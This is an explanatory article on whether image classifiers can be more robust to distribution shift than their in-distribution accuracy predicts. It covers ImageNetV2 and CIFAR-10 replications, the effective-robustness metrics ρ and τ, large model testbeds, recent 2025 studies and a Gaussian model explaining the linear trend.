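# Accuracy on the line: do training choices ever make a model more robust to distribution shift than its ordinary accuracy predicts?

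## What is effective robustness, and how is it measured?

Effective robustness is the part of an image classifier's accuracy on unfamiliar data that its accuracy on familiar data does not predict. An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture one label from a fixed list, such as "frog" or "fire truck". Researchers train it on a set of labelled images, the training set, and then grade it on a test set of images it has not seen. The share it labels correctly is its in-distribution (ID) accuracy if the test images come from the same source as the training images, and its out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy if they come from a different source with compatible labels. This change of source is called a distribution shift. Classifiers usually lose accuracy under a distribution shift, and many papers propose training methods to reduce the loss. Effective robustness measures whether such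 a method does more than make the model better in general.

### Two rebuilt test sets

The idea grew out of a worry that models might be getting better at particular test images without getting better at recognising things in general. By 2018 researchers had tuned their models against the same test images for almost ten years. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, checked this for CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny colour images in ten classes. They gathered about 2,000 new images from the larger pool that CIFAR-10 came from, following the original labelling instructions and matching the mix of sub-types within each class (the most common kind of airplane, for example, is the stealth bomber). They then tested 30 existing models on the new images. The accuracy of VGG and ResNet, two widely used families of neural network, fell from about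 93% to about 85%. The best model fell from 97% to 93% and was still the best.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues then did the same for ImageNet, the standard large benchmark, which has 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. Their new test set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 photographs. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNetV2, and by 3 to 15 points on the new CIFAR-10 images across a slightly larger set of models.

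If years of tuning were to blame, the newest models should have suffered most, since they came at the end of the longest run of tuning. On CIFAR-10 they suffered least. The ranking barely moved either: none of the 34 CIFAR-10 models shifted by more than four places, and AlexNet, an early and famous network, stood 64th on the old ImageNet images and 64th on the new ones. A straight line summed up each data set well:

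- CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7 points
- ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

Chance cannot explain the drop, because a test set of 10,000 images measures accuracy to within about a point. Retuning the models' settings for CIFAR-10 recovered only about 0.6 points. Recht and colleagues suspected that their new images were slightly harder, and they had good evidence that small choices in selecting images can change accuracy a lot. They knew each candidate photograph's selection frequency, which is the share of paid online annotators who agreed that it showed the class in question. They built three test sets from the same pool of Flickr photographs, using a different rule about selection frequency for each. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the set that became ImageNetV2, 3.2 points lower on another,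 and 2.1 points higher on the set with the most agreed-upon images. On all three sets, the models' accuracies fell close to a straight line when plotted against their original accuracies.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) attributed most of the accuracy drop from ImageNet to ImageNetV2 to bias in how the new images were selected. ImageNetV2 was meant to match ImageNet in selection frequency, but this was estimated from only about ten annotators per image, so the estimates were noisy. Flickr candidates are on average less clear than ImageNet images, which had already been filtered. A measured frequency of 75% is therefore more likely to be an overestimate for a Flickr candidate than for an ImageNet image, and matching on these measurements admitted images that were harder than their scores suggested. When 40 new annotators rated each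 image, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNetV2. Correcting for this difference left only about 3.6 of the original 11.7 points of accuracy loss unexplained.

Most of the ImageNet accuracy drop, then, came from how the new images were picked. The relationship between old and new accuracy was still linear after the correction, with a slope of about 1.01 instead of 1.13. This weakens the claim that better ImageNet models lose less accuracy on the new images. But a model's accuracy on the new images can still be predicted almost entirely from its accuracy on the old ones. What would a method have to do, then, to make a model more robust and not just more accurate?

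### Kinds of shift and ways of using a model

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) divides shifts into two types. A natural shift comes from differences in how, where or when unmodified images were collected. A synthetic shift comes from altering existing images with noise, blur, fake snow or adversarial perturbations (tiny changes computed to make a particular model fail). Most robustness research used synthetic shifts because they are easy to create and precisely defined, but deployed models mostly encounter natural ones.

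The same few test sets come up again and again in this literature.

| Test set | What changes | Type |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | New Flickr photographs, collected by repeating ImageNet's procedure | Natural |
| ObjectNet | Objects in a variety of scenes; 113 classes overlap with ImageNet | Natural |
| ImageNet-A | Web photographs in 200 classes, kept only if a ResNet-50 network got them wrong | Natural images, filtered against one model |
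| ImageNet-R | Paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes | Natural |
| CIFAR-10.2 | Another reconstruction of CIFAR-10 with new images | Natural |
| CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10 test images under 19 perturbations, such as fog and Gaussian noise | Synthetic |
| ImageNet-C | ImageNet test images with noise, blur, simulated weather or compression, at five strengths | Synthetic |
| WILDS | A family of applied tasks: satellite images from later years (FMoW), animal photographs from new camera locations (iWildCam), tissue slides from a new hospital (Camelyon17) | Natural |

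The term "in-distribution" is clear when a model learns from a single data set, but many models learn from more than one. In pretraining, a model first learns from a large auxiliary data set. In fine-tuning, its developers train it further on data for the task they care about. In zero-shot use, they apply the pretrained model without fine-tuning. For example, an ImageNet model can classify CIFAR-10 images if one enlarges the images and restricts the model's answers to the classes that the two data sets share. CLIP, a model trained on images paired with captions, doesn't need matching classes because one can build its answer options from written descriptions.

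*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) uses the convention that ID always refers to the task's training distribution, whatever other data the model has seen. For a network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, ID accuracy is accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set. The same is true for a zero-shot model that never trained on CIFAR-10, although the label "ID" is then a bit of a misnomer.

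### Why the raw numbers mislead

Suppose a new training trick raises accuracy by three points on ImageNetV2 and by 2.7 points on ordinary ImageNet. The line accounts for the whole ImageNetV2 gain, so the trick hasn't made the model more robust than its ordinary accuracy predicts. A network that improved as much on ImageNet without any training aimed at robustness would have made the same gain.

Ranking models by OOD accuracy can favour the model that loses more accuracy under shift. Taori and colleagues give the example of a model that scores 80% on the standard test and 75% under shift, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second model scores one point higher under shift, but its accuracy falls by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

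The drop in accuracy from ID to OOD data also varies with ID accuracy, even among models that sit exactly on the line. On the CIFAR-10 line above, a model with 85% ID accuracy loses about 14 points and a model with 97% loses about 6. Comparing only the drops would make the second model look more robust, because its drop is less than half as large. Less accurate models can also have small drops, and a classifier that guesses at random has none. In the ImageNet results of Recht and colleagues, AlexNet lost 12.5 points (from 56.5%) and the top network lost 10.7 (from 82.9%), but a pre-neural-network method lost just 11.0 (from 35.1%).

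### The baseline, ρ and τ

The remedy is to compare each model with what one would expect at its own ID accuracy. Taori and colleagues start from models that nobody designed for robustness and that saw no data beyond the standard training set, 78 of them for ImageNet. They measure both accuracies for each model. If the shifted test set covers only some of ImageNet's classes, they compute ID accuracy on those classes alone. Then they fit a line, though not to the raw percentages. They first pass each accuracy x through the logit function,

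logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)),

which stretches the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line. On this scale the step from 90% to 95% is longer than the step from 50% to 60%, which fits the intuition that halving a small error rate is a real achievement. The probit scale, which uses the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, does nearly the same job.

An ordinary least-squares fit on the transformed numbers gives a slope w and an intercept b. Undoing the transformation turns the line into a prediction in ordinary percentages. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, write it as

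β(x) = expit(w · logit(x) + b),

where expit is the inverse of logit. β(x) is the baseline: the OOD accuracy to expect from an ordinary model with ID accuracy x. Write acc1 for a model's ID accuracy and acc2 for its OOD accuracy. The effective robustness of a model f is then

ρ(f) = acc2(f) − β(acc1(f)).

A model on the line has ρ = 0. A model above it does better under the shift than its ordinary accuracy predicts.

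On its own, ρ is easy to game. An intervention, meaning any deliberate change to training, data or architecture, could wreck a model's ID accuracy, harm its OOD accuracy somewhat less, and leave it above the line. Hence a second number, relative robustness, which compares the altered model f′ with the model f it came from:

τ(f′) = acc2(f′) − acc2(f).

In an invented example, the baseline is logit β(x) = 0.9 · logit(x) − 0.5. A base model with 80% ID accuracy sits on the line, so its OOD accuracy is 67.9%. An intervention produces a model with 70% ID accuracy and 62% OOD accuracy. The baseline at 70% is 56.5%, so the new model's effective robustness ρ is about +5.5 points, which would look impressive in a plot. But its relative robustness τ is 62 − 67.9, or about −5.9 points. The original model is the better choice because it is more accurate on both tests.

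The two numbers are connected. Since every model's OOD accuracy equals its baseline plus its ρ,

τ(f′) = [β(acc1(f′)) − β(acc1(f))] + [ρ(f′) − ρ(f)].

The first bracket measures movement along the line, and the second measures movement off it. In the example, the intervention moved the model 11.3 points down the line and 5.5 points above it.

The opposite case is more common and easier to mistake for success. Suppose better training raises the base model's ID accuracy to 85% and the model stays on the line. Its OOD accuracy becomes 74.3%, so τ is +6.4 and ρ is zero. The model is better and worth having, but the method that produced it is not a robustness method. Taori and colleagues therefore ask for both numbers to be positive. A positive τ means that the intervention improved accuracy under the shift, and a positive ρ means that the model's OOD accuracy is higher than its ID accuracy predicts.

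If the intervention doesn't change ID accuracy, the first bracket is zero, and ρ and τ are equal if the base model was on the line. For example, if the altered model had stayed at 80% ID accuracy and reached 71% under shift, both would be +3.1. Comparing the OOD accuracy of models with equal ID accuracy is called a matched-accuracy comparison, and it doesn't require a fitted line.

A model with positive ρ can still be far from closing the gap between its accuracy on the original and shifted test sets. People have checked the labels in the natural test sets used by Taori and colleagues, and humans do about equally well on ImageNet and ImageNetV2. In principle, a classifier could therefore have no gap at all, which would put it well above the line.

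### What the result depends on

Effective robustness depends on which models are chosen as the baseline. If the fit includes models with robustness interventions that work, they pull the line up, which reduces their measured advantage. The accuracy range of the baseline models matters too, because ρ for a candidate more accurate than all of them relies on extrapolation. A single straight line may also fit the data poorly. On ImageNet-A, networks less accurate than the ResNet-50 used to filter the images score close to chance, while above that level each additional percentage point of ImageNet accuracy brings at least eight on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues therefore fit two separate pieces. Shi and colleagues leave ImageNet-A out, and they also show that the choice of in-distribution test set can change which of two models trained on different data appears more robust.

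The choice of axes can change a model's measured robustness. Suppose the models in the invented baseline all have ID accuracies between 70% and 80%. Over that narrow range, a straight line through the raw percentages fits almost as well as the logit line. Now add a model with 95% ID and 89.6% OOD accuracy. On logit axes it has ρ = 0. The raw line, extended to 95%, predicts only 84.9%, so the same model shows a robustness gain of 4.7 points that comes entirely from the choice of axes. Raw lines can also predict impossible values at the extremes. The CIFAR-10 line, for example, predicts negative accuracy for any model below 43%. Recht and colleagues found that probit axes fit their ImageNet models better than raw ones once accuracies ranged from 21% to 83%, and Taori and colleagues got their best fits with logit. The choice between probit and logit is mostly a matter of preference.

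Even on well-chosen axes, ρ is a difference in percentage points, so how much a given value means depends on the baseline accuracy. A ρ of 2 is a modest gain over a baseline of 60%, but over a baseline of 98% it means 100% accuracy.

Noise also limits how precisely a test set measures accuracy. With 2,000 test images and a true accuracy around 90%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 88.6% to 91.3%. Recht and colleagues considered that precise enough in 2018 because they were looking for drops much larger than one point. Detecting a ρ of one point takes more images. Scatter also has sources other than test-set size. In the study by Taori and colleagues, models fell closer to the line on a video-based test set with 1,109 images than on another with 2,530, whose categories match ImageNet's poorly.

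Standard models do not sit exactly on the line, and their distance from it gives a rough sense of how large ρ must be to deserve attention. On ImageNetV2, ρ is −0.77 points for a plain ResNet-50 and +1.0 for BN-Inception, which also has no robustness intervention. Half a point of effective robustness on that test set, measured on one model, is therefore not enough to show that an intervention helps.

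## How closely do different models follow one line?

On ImageNetV2 and the rebuilt versions of CIFAR-10, ordinary accuracy accounts for more than 99% of the variation in OOD accuracy among a wide range of models. The fit is looser on other natural shifts, and for one group of models on one shift, the line accounts for only about half of the variation. The usual measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the line accounts for on probit or logit axes. It is 1 if every model is on the line, and 0 if the line predicts no better than guessing the average for every model. Most of the evidence comes from two testbeds, which are large collections of models evaluated on the same test sets.

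### Models that other people had built

Taori and colleagues tested 204 existing ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. This produced about a billion predictions, roughly a hundred times the scale of earlier work. Most of the conditions alter existing images synthetically, but seven are natural shifts. They fitted the line to only the 78 standard models, which range from AlexNet to the much more accurate EfficientNet.

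For these 78 models, R² is 1.00 on ImageNetV2, 0.95 on ObjectNet, 0.95 on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 0.83 on YTBB-Robust. The last two are sets of video frames, and YTBB-Robust's categories match ImageNet's poorly. R² uses squared distances from the line, which makes the differences in fit look smaller than they are. The typical distance of a model from the line, as a share of the typical spread among models, is √(1 − R²), which is at most 7% on ImageNetV2, about 22% on ObjectNet and about 41% on YTBB-Robust.

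On ImageNet-A, models follow the two line segments described earlier, which meet in a bend, instead of a single line. The bend is at the accuracy of the ResNet-50 used to filter the dataset, which suggests that the filtering caused it. A large gain on ImageNet-A is therefore poor evidence of robustness, since models make large gains there anyway once their ordinary accuracy passes that of a ResNet-50. Taori and colleagues point to a similar jump on Swag, a language test filtered in the same way. The best model scored 59% when the test was released, and a new one scored 86% two months later.

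### Thousands of models on smaller tasks

Miller and colleagues tested whether the pattern extends beyond ImageNet and the usual neural networks. They trained more than 3,000 models, including 1,895 for CIFAR-10. They tested each model on several data sets, and often tested its intermediate versions too, for a total of about 100,000 evaluations. They also reused and extended the ImageNet testbed.

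In most of their plots, each dot is a single trained model, not an average over repeated runs, so random variation between training runs shows up as scatter.

| Training data | Shifted test set | R² (probit axes) | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, the 2018 rebuild | 0.995 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a second rebuild | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, same classes, images from ImageNet | 0.991 | 949 |
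| CIFAR-10 | STL-10, nine shared classes, images from ImageNet | 0.995 | 456 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, brightness | 0.940 | 519 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| YCB-Objects | Same rendered objects, new background textures | 0.975 | 39 |
| FMoW | Satellite images from later years | 0.984 | 162 |
| iWildCam | New camera locations, models pretrained on ImageNet | 0.881 | 66 |
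| iWildCam | New camera locations, models trained from scratch | 0.536 | 63 |

The table covers only shifts for which Miller and colleagues found a linear trend. They found none for some other shifts, such as a change of hospital. Two rows come from tasks quite unlike classifying web photographs. In YCB-Objects, the model estimates an object's position and orientation in a rendered scene. In FMoW, OOD accuracy is accuracy in the worst of five world regions, usually Africa, so the linear trend holds even when the score depends only on the weakest region.

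The iWildCam models trained from scratch may be a counterexample, but their performance is poorly measured. The score is macro F1, which gives a rare species as much weight as a common one, and many of the species have ten or fewer test images. Among models trained without weight decay (a penalty on large weights), the error bars of every network except AlexNet reach the fitted line, but those error bars are wide, and Miller and colleagues think their method may overstate them. The data therefore don't show whether the R² of 0.536 comes from real scatter among the models or from a test too noisy to show a tight line.

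### Changing one setting at a time

Finished models differ from one another in many ways, so comparing them can't show what a single setting does. Miller and colleagues therefore ran controlled variations on CIFAR-10 with three kinds of model, chosen to span low, middling and high accuracy: a ridge regression classifier (a linear method applied directly to the pixels), a random features model (a linear method applied to randomly generated features) and a ResNet. They then compared the results with the line they had already fitted to the whole testbed.

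The researchers first varied the settings that a developer normally tunes. For the ResNet, they varied the depth from 18 to 101 layers, the learning rate from 0.00001 to 10, the momentum from 0.33 to 0.99 and the weight decay from 0.00001 to 100,000. For the random features model, they varied the number of features from 1 to 16,384 and the strength of its regularization, the penalty that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. For ridge regression, they varied the regularization strength over sixteen orders of magnitude. Many of these settings work very badly, so accuracy varied widely, but the models still fell on the same line, with an R² of 0.99 on CIFAR-10.2.

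Training time didn't change the line either. Each ResNet was trained for 350 epochs (passes through the training data) and tested after every one. A network partway through training has about the OOD accuracy expected of a fully trained model with the same ID accuracy, so neither stopping early nor training longer gives extra robustness on this shift. The R² was again 0.99, although 350 snapshots of one network are much less informative than 350 separately trained networks would be.

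Finally, they varied the amount of training data by retraining the models on random subsets of 1,000 to 40,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Smaller subsets gave lower accuracy on both tests, in the proportion that the line predicts. Taori and colleagues had found the same thing on ImageNet. Cutting the training set by factors of 2 to 32 lowered accuracy but did not change effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Effective robustness also stayed the same when they trained on 500, 250 or 125 of the 1,000 classes and tested on the 125 that all the models shared. More images of the same kind therefore move a model up the line, but this may not hold for images from a different source.

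Miller and colleagues got the same result on CINIC-10, the fog corruption and FMoW as on CIFAR-10.2. On FMoW, R² stayed above 0.99 for average accuracy and above 0.91 for accuracy in the worst region.

Weight decay is the one exception among these ordinary settings. When pretrained networks were fine-tuned on iWildCam with three levels of weight decay, those with non-zero weight decay tended to sit above the line formed by those with none. This is a gain in effective robustness, but not a useful one, because the networks that scored best on both tests used no weight decay.

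### Older methods on the same line

The classical methods in the CIFAR-10 testbed are a good check on whether neural networks follow one line because they are all variations on one design. A nearest-neighbour classifier finds the training images whose pixels are closest to the new image's and copies their label, without learning any features. A random forest takes a vote among many decision trees. Kernel machines, here support vector machines with Gaussian and polynomial kernels, classify an image by a weighted comparison with training examples. Miller and colleagues gave all of these methods raw pixels as input, and they are much less accurate than modern networks.

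Classical models fall on the same line as neural networks. On CIFAR-10.1, CIFAR-10.2, CINIC-10 and STL-10, a single fit covers both with an R² above 0.99.

This check is harder to pass on ImageNet, because the line is fitted only to the standard networks and has to be extended down to the much lower accuracies of the classical methods. Miller and colleagues added random features, a random forest, a nearest-neighbour classifier and a linear model, some trained on images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. The extended line passes fairly close to these low-accuracy models on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, one of the video sets and ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of drawings of the ImageNet classes. It predicts their accuracy less well on ObjectNet, YTBB-Robust and ImageNet-A, and Miller and colleagues leave the reason open.

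### What a high R² leaves open

An R² of 0.996 is compatible with differences that a developer would care about. Let s be the standard deviation of the models' OOD accuracies on the probit scale. The typical distance from the line is then

s · √(1 − R²).

In a hypothetical testbed where OOD accuracies are centred on 50% with a standard deviation of s = 0.5 probit units, about two thirds of the models have OOD accuracies between 31% and 69%. If R² = 0.996, the typical distance from the line is 0.032 probit units, or about 1.3 percentage points for a model near 50%, which is larger than many published improvements.

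R² also depends heavily on which models are in the collection. If the typical distance from the line stays at 0.032 but the testbed includes only similar models, two thirds of them between 48% and 52%, then s is 0.05 and R² falls to about 0.6, even though no model has moved further from the line. Including very weak models widens the range and raises R². The same shift can therefore show a high R² over a wide range of models and a poor correlation among the top ones.

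Miller and colleagues' main conjecture concerns models trained by empirical risk minimization (ERM), the ordinary method of minimizing average loss on the training set. For shifts such as CIFAR-10.1, ImageNetV2 and FMoW, they conjecture that every model trained this way on the task's own data lands within one percentage point of the curve. They regard their experiments as evidence for this, not proof. Even if the conjecture is true, two models with equal ID accuracy could differ by up to two points under shift. The ρ values of the two standard networks on ImageNetV2, +1.0 and −0.77, are nearly that far apart.

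Models also don't mathematically have to fall on the line. Miller and colleagues describe an easy way to move a good classifier off it, which is to replace its answers with random guesses on some share of the images. On the invented ten-class baseline from the previous section, a model with 95% ID accuracy has 89.6% OOD accuracy. If half of its answers become random, the accuracies drop to 52.5% and 49.8%. The baseline predicts only 39.9% OOD accuracy for a model with 52.5% ID accuracy, so the altered model has an effective robustness of almost 10 points. Nobody would want this model, but it shows that the line describes the models people actually train and gives little information about which models are possible.

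The range of training recipes matters for the same reason. If nearly all the models in a testbed share a training choice, we can't tell from the testbed what would happen without it. Miller and colleagues trained their FMoW and iWildCam networks with the Adam optimizer, and the FMoW networks by default used one learning rate, no weight decay and 50 epochs. The CIFAR-10 sweeps cover an optimizer's settings thoroughly but don't include a controlled comparison between optimizers.

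A correlation across models also cannot rule out that one particular change makes a model more robust than its accuracy predicts. If a new method lifted one network three points above the line, R² would barely change in a testbed of 200 models, because that network is only one data point. Testing the method requires comparing the network's robustness with that of other models that have the same ordinary accuracy.

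### Newer vision models

Several studies from 2025 make comparisons of this kind, though none repeats the original measurement exactly. The largest, *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025), covers 326 ImageNet models, including many recent transformers (networks built on attention instead of convolution). More accurate models were again generally more robust, with robustness scored as OOD accuracy divided by ID accuracy, averaged over five test sets of drawings, silhouettes and other changes of style. This ratio usually rises along the line, so the correlation agrees with the older finding but doesn't measure how closely models follow the line.

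Their tests of training recipes bear more directly on the question. For 19 network designs, they compared ordinary training with three newer recipes, A1, A2 and A3, which combine a different loss, data augmentation and advanced optimizers. Average ID accuracy was nearly the same, at 79% for ordinary training and 80% for A1. The robustness ratio was 0.52 for ordinary training and 0.31 for A1, or roughly 41% and 25% OOD accuracy. That gap is far larger than any in the ImageNetV2 results at equal ID accuracy. It needs confirmation, however, because the same recipes also cut the ratio on ImageNet-C from 0.50 to 0.06, a drop so large that it may reflect a problem in the evaluation. The recipes also change several things at once, so the comparison can't show which change lowered the ratio.

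Ho, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, tested 3,000 transformer designs on eight shifted data sets and concluded that ID accuracy is not a very good guide to OOD accuracy. The designs differed by 1.39 points in ID accuracy on average, but by 3.80 points in OOD accuracy, and by as much as 11.85 on one shift. As in the example above, a low correlation is expected when the range of ID accuracy is this narrow, even if the models lie close to a line. If the line is steep, as on ImageNet-A, a small ID difference could also correspond to a large OOD one. The designs weren't independent either, because Ho and colleagues extracted them from three large networks, so each design inherited its weights instead of being trained separately. The results show that OOD accuracy varies among designs with similar ID accuracy, but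 not how much of that variation is distance from the line.

In *CNS-Bench* (2025), Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues used an image generator to add 14 kinds of weather and style change at increasing strength, and tested more than 40 classifiers. The models' robustness ranking changed with the kind and strength of the shift. Because the study measures robustness by how much accuracy a model loses, the ranking could change this way even if every model were exactly on a rising line for each shift. A change in the models' order by accuracy would show that some were off the line.

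*Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) reports the smallest of the new comparisons, but also the cleanest, because all twelve networks share the same architecture (ResNet-50) and training images. Each network learned its features from ImageNet images without labels, using a different method, and a final classification layer was then trained on top. Across the twelve networks, the correlation between accuracy on ImageNet and on ImageNetV2 is 0.99, which matches the earlier pattern. For ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A, the correlation with ImageNet accuracy is only between 0.6 and 0.7.

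Two of the methods, DINO and MoCo, come close to a matched-accuracy comparison:

| Method | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 75.1% | 61.4% | 18.9% | 19.2% |
| MoCo | 74.4% | 61.1% | 24.4% | 26.1% |

MoCo is slightly less accurate on ordinary images and 5.5 to 6.9 points more accurate on renditions and sketches. Both test sets have at least 30,000 images, so sampling noise can't explain the gap. ImageNet-Sketch covers all 1,000 classes, so a mismatch of classes can't explain the gap there. The cause remains uncertain because each method is represented by only one network and the methods differ in more than their training objective. But two networks with the same architecture and training images can evidently fall on the same line on ImageNetV2 and still differ by several points on sketches.

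## Why would such different models share one line?

A nearest-neighbour classifier and a ResNet have little in common besides their training images, yet both fall on the same line on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test sets. The standard theory of distribution shift doesn't predict this. Its guarantees typically have the form

|acc_D(f) − acc_D′(f)| ≤ d(D, D′),

where acc_D(f) is the ID accuracy of a model f, acc_D′(f) is its OOD accuracy, and d is a distance between the two distributions. One such distance is total variation, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any single event.

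This inequality confines every model to a wide band around the diagonal where the two accuracies are equal. Some models lose 14 points on ImageNetV2, so d must be at least 0.14 there. A model with 75% ID accuracy could then have any OOD accuracy from 61% to 89%. Miller and colleagues point out that these bounds can make OOD accuracy precisely predictable only if it nearly equals ID accuracy, whereas real models sit close to a line well below the diagonal.

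According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, a low error rate on the training distribution does not always imply a low error rate on a new one. Whether it does depends on how the two distributions are related. An explanation of the line therefore has to assume something about the shift, and probably something about the models too.

### One number per model

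Two accuracies will trace out a single curve if both depend on the same single property of the model. The earliest explanation, from Recht and colleagues in 2018, relies on this idea. They imagined that the original and new test sets mix easy and hard images in different proportions. If accuracy on hard images rises linearly with accuracy on easy ones across models, then both test accuracies are linear functions of easy-image accuracy, and so of each other. They offered this as an illustration, not as the true cause. It also gives a straight line on raw axes, but real models fit a line better on probit axes.

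Their 2019 version replaced the two groups with a continuous scale. Every image has a hardness, which follows a normal distribution, and every model has a skill. Suppose a model with skill s correctly classifies an image of hardness h with probability Φ(s − h), where Φ is the cumulative curve of the standard normal distribution. If a test set has mean hardness m and standard deviation v, the model's accuracy on it is

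Φ((s − m) / √(1 + v²)).

The probit scale undoes Φ, so probit accuracy is a linear function of s on every test set of this kind. Plotting probit accuracy on one such test set against another therefore gives a line. Miller and colleagues object that it is unclear what "hardness" corresponds to in real images. The model also assumes that one number is enough to describe a classifier, which is much of what needs explaining.

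### A Gaussian model of the line

Miller and colleagues started from an explicit distribution of data instead, and derived the single number from it. Their task has two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, which are equally common. An example x is a list of d numbers, and given its class it follows a normal distribution:

x given y ~ N(μy, σ²I).

The two classes are clouds of points centred on μ and −μ, with the same spread σ in every direction. Each classifier is linear, with a weight vector θ, and predicts the class from the sign of θᵀx.

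A classifier is right when y·θᵀx is positive. This quantity is normally distributed with mean θᵀμ and standard deviation ‖θ‖σ, so

acc_D(θ) = Φ(θᵀμ / (‖θ‖σ)).

The probit of ID accuracy is therefore θᵀμ/(‖θ‖σ), the distance from the class centre to the decision boundary, measured in units of noise.

The shift then changes the centre and the spread:

μ′ = αμ + βΔ and σ′ = γσ.

Here α shrinks or stretches the separation between the classes, γ changes the noise, and Δ is a random direction, a vector of length 1 in which the centre moves by an amount β. (This β is a fixed number and has nothing to do with the baseline function β(x) in the definition of effective robustness.) Putting the new values into the accuracy formula gives

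Φ⁻¹(acc_D′(θ)) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc_D(θ)) + (β/(γσ)) · (θ/‖θ‖)ᵀΔ.

The first term is a straight line through the origin with slope α/γ, which is the same for every classifier. Only the second term can take a classifier off the line, and its size depends on how closely θ points along Δ. Theorem 1 bounds it. If θ is independent of Δ, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

|Φ⁻¹(acc_D′(θ)) − (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc_D(θ))| ≤ (β/(γσ)) · √(2 log(2/δ) / d).

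The deviation shrinks like d^(−1/2) because independently chosen directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular, so moving the class centres along Δ has little effect on the classifier's accuracy.

With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with 95% ID accuracy has a probit of 1.645. Multiplying by 0.7 gives 1.151, which corresponds to 87.5% OOD accuracy. A classifier with 90% ID accuracy has an OOD accuracy of about 81.5%.

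Miller and colleagues simulated this case with 100,000 dimensions, β = 0.5 and σ of about 0.03. The second term then has a typical size of 0.05 probit units, or about one percentage point for the classifier at 87.5%. With 1,000 dimensions, the term would be ten times larger, and classifiers with 95% ID accuracy would commonly have OOD accuracy between 74% and 95%. In the simulation, logistic and ridge regression followed the predicted line, as did nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests, which the theorem doesn't cover.

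The independence condition matters most for whether training choices can make a classifier more robust than its ID accuracy predicts. Any procedure that computes θ from ID data alone gives a classifier independent of Δ, whatever its loss function, regularization, optimizer or number of examples. So in this model, no such choice can produce effective robustness beyond a small random scatter.

### Where the Gaussian model predicts no line

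The derivation also shows which changes would move models off the line, such as training on data that carry information about Δ. Miller and colleagues simulated this by adding 50 or 100 training examples from a third distribution centred near the shifted one. OOD accuracy rose, ID accuracy fell, and classifiers trained with the same number of extra examples roughly formed their own line. Pretraining on outside data might work the same way.

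The linear relationship also fails if someone chooses the shift to target a particular model. In another simulation, Miller and colleagues moved the class centres by only 0.015, directly against one classifier. With the settings above, that lowers the classifier's accuracy by 0.47 probit units, from 87.5% to about 75%. Adversarial perturbations are shifts of this kind, and ImageNet-A comes close because its images were filtered against a ResNet-50.

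The third possibility is a change in the shape of the noise. Suppose the noise has a covariance matrix Σ that differs between directions, and the shift adds equal noise in all of them, so that Σ′ = Σ + σ′²I. Both probit accuracies still have θᵀμ on top, but they now divide it by √(θᵀΣθ) and √(θᵀΣ′θ). The ratio of ID to OOD probit accuracy is

√(1 + σ′²‖θ‖² / θᵀΣθ),

which differs from one classifier to another, so no single slope works for all of them.

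The effect can be large. If quiet features have noise variance 0.005 and noisy ones have 0.5, adding noise of variance 0.125 to all of them multiplies the quiet features' noise variance by 26 and the noisy features' by 1.25. A classifier with 95% ID accuracy then falls to about 63% if it relies only on quiet features, and to about 93% if it relies only on noisy ones.

In this setting, a training choice does increase effective robustness. Ridge regularization penalizes ‖θ‖², which discourages a classifier from putting very large weights on a few quiet features. In simulations by Miller and colleagues, the classifiers with strong OOD accuracy were those with stronger ridge penalties. An L1 penalty, which limits the sum of the absolute weights, did not give good OOD accuracy. So ridge regularization helps here because it suits this shift, not because regularization makes models more robust in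 general.

### Testing the covariance condition

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values, so the covariance of CIFAR-10 images is far from isotropic (equal in all directions and uncorrelated between pixels). Adding isotropic noise changes the shape of the covariance, and CIFAR-10 models show no clear line on the Gaussian-noise version of CIFAR-10-C. If the change in shape is the cause, as this part of the theory implies, then noise with the same covariance as the images should restore the line.

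Miller and colleagues compared isotropic noise with covariance-matched noise of similar magnitude, using the same collection of models. R² was 0.44 with isotropic noise and 0.93 with covariance-matched noise. This is good evidence that covariance matters, since the theory predicted the direction of the result. But the fit with covariance-matched noise is still looser than the fit on CIFAR-10.2, and the experiment covers only one kind of corruption on one data set. The theory also doesn't explain why the fog corruption gives a tight line, or why many corruptions give a more linear relationship on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C.

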